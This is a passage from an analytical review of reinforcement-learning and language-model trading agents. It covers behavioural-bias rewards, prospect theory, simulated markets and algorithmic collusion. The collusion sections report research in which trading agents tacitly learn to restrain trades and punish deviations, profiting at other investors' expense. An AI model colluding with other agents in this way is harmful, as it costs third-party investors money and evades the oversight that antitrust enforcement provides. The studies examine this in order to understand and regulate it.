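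Even a profit would have been weak evidence that the agents could trade profitably on other prices. They trained for 50 passes through the price series, and the paper describes no separate prices for testing. With ten price ranges, each range contains about 20 price changes, so the average change in some ranges will be positive by chance. An agent could learn to buy in those ranges and make money on this series but not on others.

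### Starting with shares

Agents that began with 5 or 10 shares had positive Sharpe ratios and cumulative returns, and did much better than those that began with none. Liu He suggests that a starting position gives the agent immediate feedback, and recommends using one when training real systems.

A simpler explanation is that every agent traded on the same price series. The net price change over 199 steps has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 14 dollars, so an agent holding ten shares throughout would typically gain or lose something like 140 dollars by luck. If the series happened to rise, or rose for long enough before the agents sold, every agent with shares would benefit. The successes with 5 and 10 shares are not independent evidence, because both groups owned the same stock over the same 200 days. Averaging over runs would not help, because the price seed was always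 42 even though the random seed varied between runs. Running the comparison on a few hundred new price series would settle the matter, and the advantage should disappear on average.

### A formula for the best multiplier

The appendix also gives a formula for the loss multiplier that maximises expected utility:

λ* = 1 + 2a × E[r | r < 0] / E[r² | r < 0]

where a is a positive number that measures risk aversion, and the two averages cover only the periods with losses. The average loss is negative and the average squared loss is positive, so λ* is always below 1. The paper restricts λ to 1 or more. For the random walk with a = 0.1, the formula gives 0.84, which would mean caring less about losses than gains.

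The appendix also contains an algebraic error. Solving its equation correctly puts 2a in the denominator and changes the answer for the same example to −3.0, which means that losses increase the agent's utility. The underlying problem is that the utility being maximised includes the multiplier, λ. A higher λ lowers the utility of every loss, so an agent that could choose λ would always prefer a lower one. A useful formula would judge the agent's trades by a measure that doesn't include λ, such as the client's utility.

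### What multiplying losses leaves out

Prospect theory includes much more than a dislike of losses, and Liu He acknowledges that simple scaling may be too crude. The first omission is a lasting reference point. The multiplied reward compares each portfolio value with the value one step earlier, so it does not depend on what the agent paid for a stock. If the stock falls by 10 dollars and then recovers, the agent's rewards with λ = 2 are −20 and +10, although it has lost nothing overall. Like a plain profit reward, the multiplied reward gives the agent no reason to sell winners and keep losers.

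The second omission is risk-seeking after losses. Given a choice between a certain loss of 10 dollars and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing, an agent with λ = 2 values both options at −20 and is indifferent. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function, the certain loss is worth −17.1 and the gamble −15.7, so the person gambles. The multiplier also leaves probabilities undistorted, so the agent has no extra preference for unlikely, large gains.

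The remaining effect is a penalty for risk that increases with how often the agent receives a reward, as in myopic loss aversion. Suppose returns are independent and normally distributed, and λ is 2. Holding a stock then earns a positive expected reward only if its Sharpe ratio is above 0.276 per step. In annual terms, the threshold is about 4.4 with daily rewards, 0.96 with monthly rewards and 0.28 with yearly ones. The S&P 500 had an annual ratio of 0.34 in Moody and Saffell's test from 1970 to 1994, so an agent with this reward would have held the index if rewarded yearly, but not if rewarded daily or monthly. Using real prices would therefore not fix the design by itself, because an agent with daily rewards would mostly learn to stay in cash.

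### Learning with cumulative prospect theory

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to combine reinforcement learning with the whole theory. They used the 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, which weights an outcome according to its rank among all the possible outcomes. The agent maximises the CPT-value of its total reward X:

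CPT(X) = ∫ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The functions u⁺ and u⁻ measure how much gains and losses matter, and w⁺ and w⁻ distort their probabilities. If the probabilities are not distorted and u⁺ and u⁻ equal the size of the gain or loss, the formula gives the ordinary average.

The program runs many episodes, sorts the results and gives each one a weight that depends on its rank. Suppose ten episodes all end in a gain. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 10%. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the best gets about 19%, the fifth best 5% and the worst 29%.

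Q-learning cannot maximise this value directly, because the weight of today's profit depends on where the final total will rank. It cannot maximise the Sharpe ratio directly for a similar reason. To maximise the CPT-value, Prashanth and colleagues change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the resulting CPT-values. They proved that the method converges and tested it on traffic signals, where the outcomes were drivers' delays. The distortion makes learning slow. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes for an ordinary average, but the guarantee requires almost ten times as many for a weighting function with the shape that Tversky and Kahneman estimated.

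The best policy may also have to be random. Suppose option A pays 10 dollars for certain, and option B has a 10% chance of paying 60 dollars. Leaving aside the curvature of the value function, A is worth 10 to the agent and B about 11.2, because the agent overweights the small chance of winning. But choosing B with 80% probability and A otherwise is worth 11.4. An agent that maximises its average reward would always take A, because B pays only 6 dollars on average.

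*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) presents a more efficient method. A standard policy-gradient algorithm makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's total reward. This method replaces the total with a score based on its size relative to the reference point and its rank among other episodes. The only extra computation is sorting the results. The number of episodes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, rather than with the number itself as in the earlier method. This matters for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Like Tamar and colleagues' algorithm, the method isn't guaranteed to find the best possible policy.

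They also prove that the agent doesn't need its whole history if the state includes the time and the reward accumulated so far. The accumulated reward shows whether the agent is ahead or behind, which the loss multiplier does not, so the agent can take more risk when it is behind.

### Biases inside Q-learning

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) makes one change to Q-learning, applying an S-shaped function to the difference between what the agent has just learned about an action's value and its previous estimate. The paper shows that this reproduces key effects of prospect theory without a separate function for distorting probabilities.

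This method measures gains and losses against what the agent expected. In a simple version, negative surprises count double. If an action wins or loses 1 dollar with equal probability, its estimated value settles at −0.33, compared with −0.50 for a reward that multiplies losses by λ = 2. If the action always loses 1 dollar, the estimate settles at −1, because an expected loss is no surprise, compared with −2 for the multiplied reward. An investor who expected a gain of 5% and got 3% would feel a loss under this method and a gain under the multiplied reward. Neither method uses the purchase price as its reference point, and trading records would be needed to show which is closer to real investors.

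*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) instead calculates a CPT-value for each action in each state to mimic a human operator, and gives conditions under which the calculation converges. The agents in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) learn payoffs in repeated games by ordinary Q-learning, so the bias does not alter their beliefs about payoffs. It affects only their choices, which maximise prospect value instead of expected reward.

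In *Limited or Biased* (2022), Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan biased both an investor's beliefs and its reward. The investor traded in a simulated stock market, starting each day with 10,000 dollars and placing at most one small order a minute. The researchers trained a neural network to predict what the market would do next, then altered the predictions to make unlikely events seem more likely. They trained the investor on the altered predictions with a prospect-theory reward.

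The resulting investor avoided risk when it was ahead and sought risk when it was behind, as the theory predicts. Its decisions depended mainly on how many shares it held, and its profits varied a lot from day to day, which would make it unattractive to a fund. Liu and colleagues also trained an optimistic investor, whose predictions overstated the chance of good outcomes. It held large positions and traded aggressively, which is much closer to overconfidence than a lower exploration rate is.

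### Biased agents on real prices

Lepel and Barakat tested their method on bitcoin prices from May 2018 to March 2022. The agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out, and its reward was the log return after fees and interest. They varied the reference point and the curvature of the value function and reported the CPT-value each agent achieved.

These values can't be compared as if they were profits. Agents with a lower reference point scored higher, but lowering the reference point raises the score of any given trade. Agents with a more curved value function also scored higher, because raising a number below 1 to a smaller power makes it larger. A log return of 0.05 becomes 0.07 with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, and 0.22 with an exponent of 0.5. The test was meant to show that the method runs on market data, and it did, but it doesn't show that prospect theory helps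 an agent make money.

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, studied a different bias, following the crowd. They trained agents on about two years of hourly prices for the cryptocurrencies AAVE, Ethereum Classic and SUI. Each agent could be out of the market, half invested or fully invested. The basic reward was the return after costs, divided by recent volatility, with a penalty for being invested during a crash. A "rational" agent had extra penalties for volatility and turnover, and a "herd-follower" received a bonus for being invested after prices rose and out of the market after they fell.

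The herd-followers had the most frequent spells of large losses, though these were short, and their Sharpe ratios were weakest when trends reversed. The rational agents had the steadiest ratios in the cases where they traded. In two of the three currencies, the rational agent trained with a policy-gradient method moved everything into cash and stayed there. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to a strong volatility penalty. A risk penalty can therefore stop an agent from trading, as a loss multiplier can.

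This is a weak test of whether herding costs money. The findings come from one training run per configuration and a visual inspection of charts. The rational agents lacked the herd-followers' bonus and also had different penalties. Consecutive hourly returns were almost unrelated, so an agent had little to gain from copying the last hour's move.

The bonus also limits what such an agent can reveal. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves that a half-invested agent that considers only its next reward will always follow the trend if the bonus is larger than

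(size of expected return + trading cost) ÷ volatility + crash penalty

For example, with an expected return of 0.1%, a cost of 0.1%, volatility of 1% and a crash penalty of 0.5, any bonus above 0.7 makes the agent buy after every rise, even if it expects to lose money. Because this behaviour comes from the designer's choice of bonus, it can show what herding does to a portfolio but not why or how strongly people herd.

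### Bias or ordinary risk control

Researchers can improve risk-adjusted results without giving the agent a human bias. Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, used recursive utility, a standard economic model that treats dislike of risk separately from willingness to wait. Over ten successive training and test periods on South Korean exchange-traded funds, the agent had a better Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown and cumulative return than an agent trained on an ordinary discounted reward. Chang argues that consistent, rational preferences suit machines because machines don't have human biases. The composite reward of Srivastava and colleagues also penalises losses to control risk, not to model psychology.

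Behaviour that looks like a bias can come from maximising plain reward. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) describes agents with no built-in loss aversion in an environment where some states end the run. Ordinary Q-learning, without a model of the environment, produced an S-shaped value function, greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, and a region where the agent took desperate gambles. The learned values correlated at 0.98 with the exact ones when the agent's resources tended to grow, and at 1.00 when they tended to shrink.

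Suppose, for example, that a trader has 100 dollars, expects to earn another 30 if the account stays open, and will have it closed if it falls to 80. Losing 20 dollars then costs the trader 50, including the 30 in expected earnings. The trader should refuse to risk 20 dollars at even odds unless the possible gain is at least 50, which looks like a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.5. If the account is about to be closed anyway, a gamble that might save it becomes attractive. If an agent with a loss multiplier did better in such a market, the multiplier might only be compensating for a loss limit that the designer had left out of the simulation. Simulating the limit directly, as with the client who closes an account after a large drawdown, would be more reliable.

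None of these studies trains the same agent with and without a human bias on real prices and then compares profit at the same level of risk. Matching risk matters because a loss-averse agent usually takes smaller positions. If its maximum drawdown falls from 20% to 10% and its excess return falls from 8% to 4%, the client could have achieved much the same by putting half the money in a safe asset. A fair test would also include an agent with an ordinary penalty for variance, adjusted until both agents had the same average volatility. If the loss-averse agent still did better over many periods, that would be evidence of a benefit specific to loss aversion.

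### Whether biased agents trade like people

A biased agent that makes no extra money could still be a good model of a human trader, but Liu He measured only Sharpe ratios and cumulative returns, which don't show whether the agents had become more like human traders. A direct test would use Odean's method to compare how readily an agent sells its winners and its losers.

Huang (2023), in *Scalable, Robust and Unbiased Reinforcement Learning-based System Designs for Financial Portfolio Management*, measured the disposition effect in reinforcement-learning agents with no added bias and in human investors whose trades are public on the Ethereum blockchain. The agents managed portfolios of 18 cryptocurrencies from December 2021 to September 2022. Their disposition effect was significantly smaller than the human investors', and below the human average in most months. This gives a benchmark for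 biased agents, since a realistic one should come closer to the human figure than these agents did.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) tests the behaviour of trading agents built on language models. For each of four models, the researchers compared 16 agents given strong loss aversion with 16 given weak loss aversion, and checked every ten days whether the agents kept their trading style after losses. Agents with stronger loss aversion should be slower to switch. In 76% to 84% of random pairings of one agent from each group, depending on the model, the strongly loss-averse agent was slower to switch. The agents therefore acted roughly as designed, but testing whether they resemble real investors would require the same measurement on people's trades.

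## Simulated markets with several learning traders

A backtest leaves out the agent's effect on prices and on other traders. Pippas and colleagues note that agents in this literature "typically do not affect the environment", an assumption unrealistic for large investors. A backtest also can't show how traders' behaviour produces prices. Researchers study both problems in artificial markets, where the price comes from the traders' orders.

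### Price impact and other traders' reactions

Suppose an agent knows that a stock will rise from 100 to 101 dollars tomorrow. Every 1,000 shares it buys today raise the price by one cent, and the whole order trades at the resulting price.

| Shares bought | Purchase price | Profit in a backtest | Profit with price impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100.10 dollars | 10,000 dollars | 9,000 dollars |
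| 50,000 | 100.50 dollars | 50,000 dollars | 25,000 dollars |
| 100,000 | 101.00 dollars | 100,000 dollars | 0 dollars |

The best order is 50,000 shares, which closes half the gap between today's price and tomorrow's. An agent trained on fixed prices would learn to buy as many shares as it could afford.

A designer can add an estimate of price impact to the trading costs, but the backtest still leaves out other traders' reactions. Rivals may find the same pattern and trade on it until it stops being profitable. *PAMS* (2023), which presents a platform for artificial market simulations, proposes testing whether deep-learning traders cancel out each other's profits as their numbers grow. Even a single learner can change the patterns it learns from. In *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022), the learner's orders made price moves more likely to reverse.

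### Why a correct position can lose money

According to the "marginal investor" defence of traditional finance theory, rational investors correct other people's mistakes because doing so is profitable. Two well-known papers from the 1990s explain why they may not.

The first is *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990), by Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann. In their model, two assets pay the same certain dividend. One always costs 1, while the price of the other depends on demand. A share μ of traders, the noise traders, misjudge the second asset's future price by an amount ρₜ, which varies randomly around an average of ρ*. The rest are rational but risk averse, and they have to sell after one period. The price of the second asset is then

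1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − aμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

where r is the interest rate, a measures risk aversion and σ² is the variance of ρₜ. The second term is the effect of today's mood and the third that of the noise traders' average optimism. The last term is a discount for the risk that their mood will be worse when the rational traders have to sell.

Suppose half the traders are noise traders, with ρ* = 0 and σ = 0.1, and let r be 5% and a be 1. The second asset then costs about 0.955 on average, 4.5% less than an asset with identical dividends, and its price has a standard deviation of 4.8%. Rational traders leave this gap open because it may widen before they sell. Noise traders who are moderately overoptimistic can earn higher average returns than rational traders because they hold more of the discounted asset. Losses therefore may not drive them out of the market.

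Shleifer and Robert Vishny described another difficulty in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Professional traders mostly invest other people's money, and clients often leave after losses. Suppose a stock is worth 100 dollars but trades at 80, and a fund buys 1.25 shares with 100 dollars of its clients' money. The price falls to 60 before it recovers to 100. Clients who wait end with 125 dollars. If they withdraw half of their money when the price is 60, they get 37.50 dollars then and 62.50 after the recovery, so they only break even, although the fund was right about the stock's value. If they withdraw everything at 60, they end with 75 dollars.

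A backtest can include clients who leave after a large drawdown, but not how the fund's forced sales push the price down further. That fall may cause other funds holding the same stock to lose clients and sell too.

### Familiar price patterns without loss aversion

Researchers usually judge an artificial market by whether it reproduces patterns common to real markets. These include fat tails, meaning extreme returns are more frequent than a normal distribution predicts, and volatility clustering, the tendency of large price changes, up or down, to follow one another. *Development of an agent-based speculation game for higher reproducibility* (2019) lists 11 such patterns.

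Anything that makes a market alternate between calm and volatile periods can produce fat tails, even if returns within each period are normally distributed. Excess kurtosis, a measure of fat tails, is zero for a normal distribution. If each day's return is drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1% on nine days out of ten and 3% on the tenth, excess kurtosis is about 5.3.

In *Stock market microstructure inference via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Lussange and Lazarevich (2019) simulated a market in which every trader learns by reinforcement learning and submits orders to a central order book, which matches buyers with sellers. After calibration to London Stock Exchange data from 2007 to 2018, the model reproduced how real price changes relate to earlier ones over several time intervals. This test is only moderately demanding because calibration adjusts a model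 to fit the data. *Stock price formation* (2019) uses the same kind of market to study what happens when agents copy the most or least successful trader, or when more of them trade at random.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation*, also found realistic patterns in a market of learning agents. Some agents were market makers, and others traded against their offers. They also examined how the agents responded to a flash crash, a sudden and very steep fall in prices. Rule-based traders are poorly suited to this test because they may keep following rules that no longer make sense.

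*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence about loss aversion. Its baseline market has 1,000 traders who don't learn. Each one forecasts the price from the stock's underlying value, the recent trend and random noise, then places the order that maximises expected utility. The utility function is standard for a risk-averse investor, with no reference point and no extra weight on losses. The table compares this market with 18 large Japanese stocks, using one-minute returns.

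| Measure | Real stocks | Baseline simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 7.85 | 5.11 |
| Correlation between sizes of price changes one minute apart | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| The same, ten minutes apart | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Correlation between size of price change and trading volume | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Fat tails and some volatility clustering therefore appear without loss aversion, so finding them in real prices is not evidence that traders are loss averse. It isn't evidence that traders are rational either, because the baseline traders' forecasts follow trends and contain random errors, even though their preferences are orderly.

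The match is also only partial, because volatility clustering almost disappears after ten minutes in the simulation but lasts longer in real prices. It also faded much too quickly in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*. These simulated markets lack something that prolongs volatile periods. It could be a human bias, but it could also be the steady arrival of news or large investors who spread their orders over days.

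### When a profit reward feeds a bubble

Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, tested how the effect of the same profit reward varies with a trader's experience. Their simulated stock market had a market maker, 500 noise traders and 50 value traders, who bought below the stock's underlying value and sold above it. It also had eight momentum traders and five herding traders, who all followed trends. The herding traders used orders that executed immediately, which could start a bubble. They had to stop trading after 12,000 seconds, and the value traders then brought the price back down.

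Each minute, the learner could buy a fixed number of shares, sell the same number, or do nothing. Its reward was the change in the value of its cash and shares. The researchers trained five versions, with bubbles in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training sessions, and then ran each version 1,000 times in new bubble scenarios.

| Result in bubble scenarios | Trained without bubbles | Trained only on bubbles |
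|---|---|---|
| Average profit, as a share of starting cash | 45% | 99% |
| Average bubble duration | 68 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average size of bubble, relative to the first agent | 100% | 80% |

The agent without bubble experience followed short-term trends and amplified bubbles, while the experienced agent behaved like a value trader and tended to suppress them. Both had the same reward, so an observer who saw only their trades might wrongly conclude that one preferred to follow the crowd. Zhu and colleagues suggest that real markets could go through a similar cycle, in which a crash makes bubbles less likely until traders' memories fade.

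The bubbles began with traders programmed to chase trends, so the experiment doesn't show that profit-seeking traders create bubbles by themselves. The herding traders always stopped at the same time, which made the crashes more regular than real ones and probably easier to learn from. The finding about inexperienced agents probably applies to any agent whose training data contain no crash, whatever its reward.

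### Learning traders that hold back

Traders who know a stock's true value can earn more by trading less. Suppose that two traders know the stock in the first example will be worth $101, and that their combined orders raise its price by one cent per 1,000 shares.

| What the traders do | Shares each | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 33,333 | 100.67 dollars | 11,111 dollars |
| Act as a cartel | 25,000 | 100.50 dollars | 12,500 dollars |
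| One leaves the cartel | 37,500 and 25,000 | 100.63 dollars | 14,063 and 9,375 dollars |

The cartel earns 12.5% more than the competitors, but each member would earn more by leaving it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) examined whether learning agents could sustain such a cartel without communicating. They used an extended version of Albert Kyle's 1985 market model.

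In each period, two Q-learning agents see the exact value of an asset that lasts only one period. They also see the previous period's price and value. Each chooses one of 15 order sizes, and its reward is its trading profit:

(value − price) × quantity

A noise trader places random orders. A market maker, who sees only the combined orders, sets a price that balances accuracy against the cost of holding inventory. "Information-insensitive" investors ignore news and buy more when the price is low. Dou and colleagues compare them to small investors who trade on charts.

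Their index of collusion is 0 if the agents earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and a session counted as finished only when no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

### Two ways to reach the same outcome

With little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, the index was about 0.75, and the agents earned about 10% more than the competitive profit. They had learned something close to a "price-trigger" strategy, in which traders limit their trading until the price moves so much that one of them has probably stopped doing so.

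Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order that moved the price against the agents. An order equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual trade did not change their behaviour. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both agents traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time. In the period after that, they still traded slightly more aggressively than usual. When the researchers stopped showing the agents the previous price, the index fell to zero.

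The agents learned this without any model of each other. Early in training, when both mostly acted at random, large orders earned the most. As random exploration declined, both placed large orders all the time, which made those orders less profitable and lowered their estimated values. Eventually, small orders had the higher estimate in periods that followed a moderate price move. When both agents placed small orders, they caused another moderate move, so the pattern sustained itself. After a large price move, large orders still had the higher estimate, which worked as a punishment.

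With heavy noise trading, an agent could no longer tell from the price what the other had done. The agents didn't react to unexpected orders, nor did they react when the researchers forced one of them to trade more at the other's expense. They still earned more than the competitive profit, this time because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

Suppose a large order earns 12 on average with a standard deviation of 300, while a small order reliably earns 10. At the study's learning rate of 0.01, the agent's estimate for the large order keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 21, even after long experience. If the estimate rises too high, the agent continues to place large orders, and their results bring it back down. But if bad luck pushes the estimate below 10, the agent stops placing large orders and rarely gets the chance to correct it. Both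 agents therefore trade too cautiously, which raises their joint profit.

These agents are rewarded only for profit, but a learning error makes them act as if they disliked risk. A researcher could easily mistake this error for a preference.

The discount factor affects the two mechanisms differently. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.95 increased collusion in the market with little noise, because agents gave more weight to future punishment, but made almost no difference in the noisy market. A designer who chooses a high discount factor to help an agent plan ahead could therefore also make collusion easier. Adding more informed agents generally reduced collusion in both markets.

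The agents profit from their restraint at other investors' expense. In the market with little noise, each agent earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. In the noisy market, each agent again earned about 54, with 88 of their combined profit coming from the information-insensitive investors and 20 from the noise trader. Collusion also made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so a given order moved the price further.

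### Whether this is collusion, and whether it could happen

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", counting 322 variants of it in 44 pages. He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say did not exist. His objection is strongest for the noisy market, where neither agent responds to the other. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers might not call this collusion. In the market with little noise, the agents do punish deviations, as members of a cartel would. Investors lose money whatever the behaviour is called, but the word matters in law because, according to Dou and colleagues, antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent.

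The time the agents needed to learn raises a bigger doubt. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade per second, 20 million periods is more than three years of US stock-market hours, and market conditions would change long before then. Dou and colleagues point out that trading firms can train agents much faster in simulations. But a firm's simulation would need realistic versions of its rivals' agents, and an agent that had learned to cooperate with those might not cooperate with the real ones.

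Newer algorithms may need much less time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied two sellers whose algorithms set product prices. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations they learned punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable. Demand in that model was not random, so the model is much closer to the low-noise market than to a typical stock market.

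Other recent work studies how agents execute large orders. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links above-competitive results to agents' memory, which fits the finding that collusion disappeared when agents couldn't see the previous price. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) examines collusive behaviour in the same kind of task. A regulator might respond by limiting trading agents' memory, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could worsen the learning error that causes over-cautious trading.

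All of this evidence comes from simulations, and Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It shows that agents rewarded only for profit can reach a collusive outcome without being told to. The study doesn't establish whether any have colluded in a real market, and high profits alone wouldn't prove that they had, since a firm with better information would also earn more than its competitors.

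### Traders built on language models

A trader built on a language model usually gets written instructions instead of a reward. Researchers hope that such models have learned human habits from their training text, so that designers would not have to specify each bias by hand.

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) uses a language model only to choose the traders' characteristics. It runs 500 simulations, each with 100 traders of four types. The crash becomes worse mainly because market makers withdraw as volatility rises, which leaves fewer offers to trade against. The designers wrote the rules that each type follows, so the simulation can show how far a crash would spread if market makers behaved this way, but evidence that they do must come from real order books.

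Hashimoto and colleagues let a language model decide whether to buy or sell. They wanted to explain why, in real markets, stocks close to their all-time high tend to have lower returns afterwards. In the Japanese data, the relationship had an average slope of −0.073 over ten days, so a stock at its high would be expected to return about 0.7 percentage points less than one 10% below its high.

The researchers replaced up to five of the 1,000 baseline traders with traders that used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and placed larger orders. They ran each version five times.

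| Language-model traders | Average slope over ten days | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.001 | 0.076 |
| 1 | −0.067 | 0.078 |
| 2 | −0.042 | 0.051 |
| 3 | −0.032 | 0.052 |
| 4 | −0.120 | 0.115 |
| 5 | −0.131 | 0.190 |

The slope is negative in every version with language-model traders, as Hashimoto and colleagues expected. But with only five runs per version, none of the averages differs from zero at the 95% confidence level. Combining the 25 runs gives an average slope of −0.078, which is 1.9 standard errors below the slope in the market without language models. This difference is suggestive, and about 50 more runs would probably show whether it is real.

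A second experiment tested single decisions. Each model held ten shares bought at 300 dollars and chose between buying and selling, 100 times in each situation. GPT-4o sold 97 times when the price was above 300 and at a record high, and 10 times when it was below 300 and at a record low. Llama and a third model, Qwen-2.5 7B, also tended to sell winners and buy more of the losers.

This looks like a very strong disposition effect, but the models could not choose to do nothing, unlike real investors, who do nothing on most days. The prompt also showed them their unrealised gain and the record high and low, so it supplied the reference points the researchers were looking for. Selling after a rise is also sensible if the price tends to return to an underlying value, as it does in this simulated market. The researchers could have separated loss aversion from a belief that prices will reverse by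 changing the purchase price while keeping the current price and its history the same.

The prompt told the traders to keep their portfolios balanced, and they held between 11% and 48% in the stock nearly all of the time. Hashimoto and colleagues treat this balance as a sign of sensible risk management, but it may simply reflect the instruction.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compared language models with people in a laboratory market where human participants typically create bubbles and crashes. The traders know the asset's true value, and the models mostly kept the price close to it. Because the models were more rational than human traders, a regulator who tested a new trading rule on them could underestimate the danger of a bubble. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites this paper in its work on collusion among language-model traders.

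The models' strategies also varied less than people's, which could be a problem if many firms used the same model to trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market of naive traders can produce good prices when their errors are independent, but agents with the same training data or underlying model may make the same errors. In De Long and colleagues' model, too, noise traders create risk for everyone else only because they are all too optimistic or too pessimistic at the same time.
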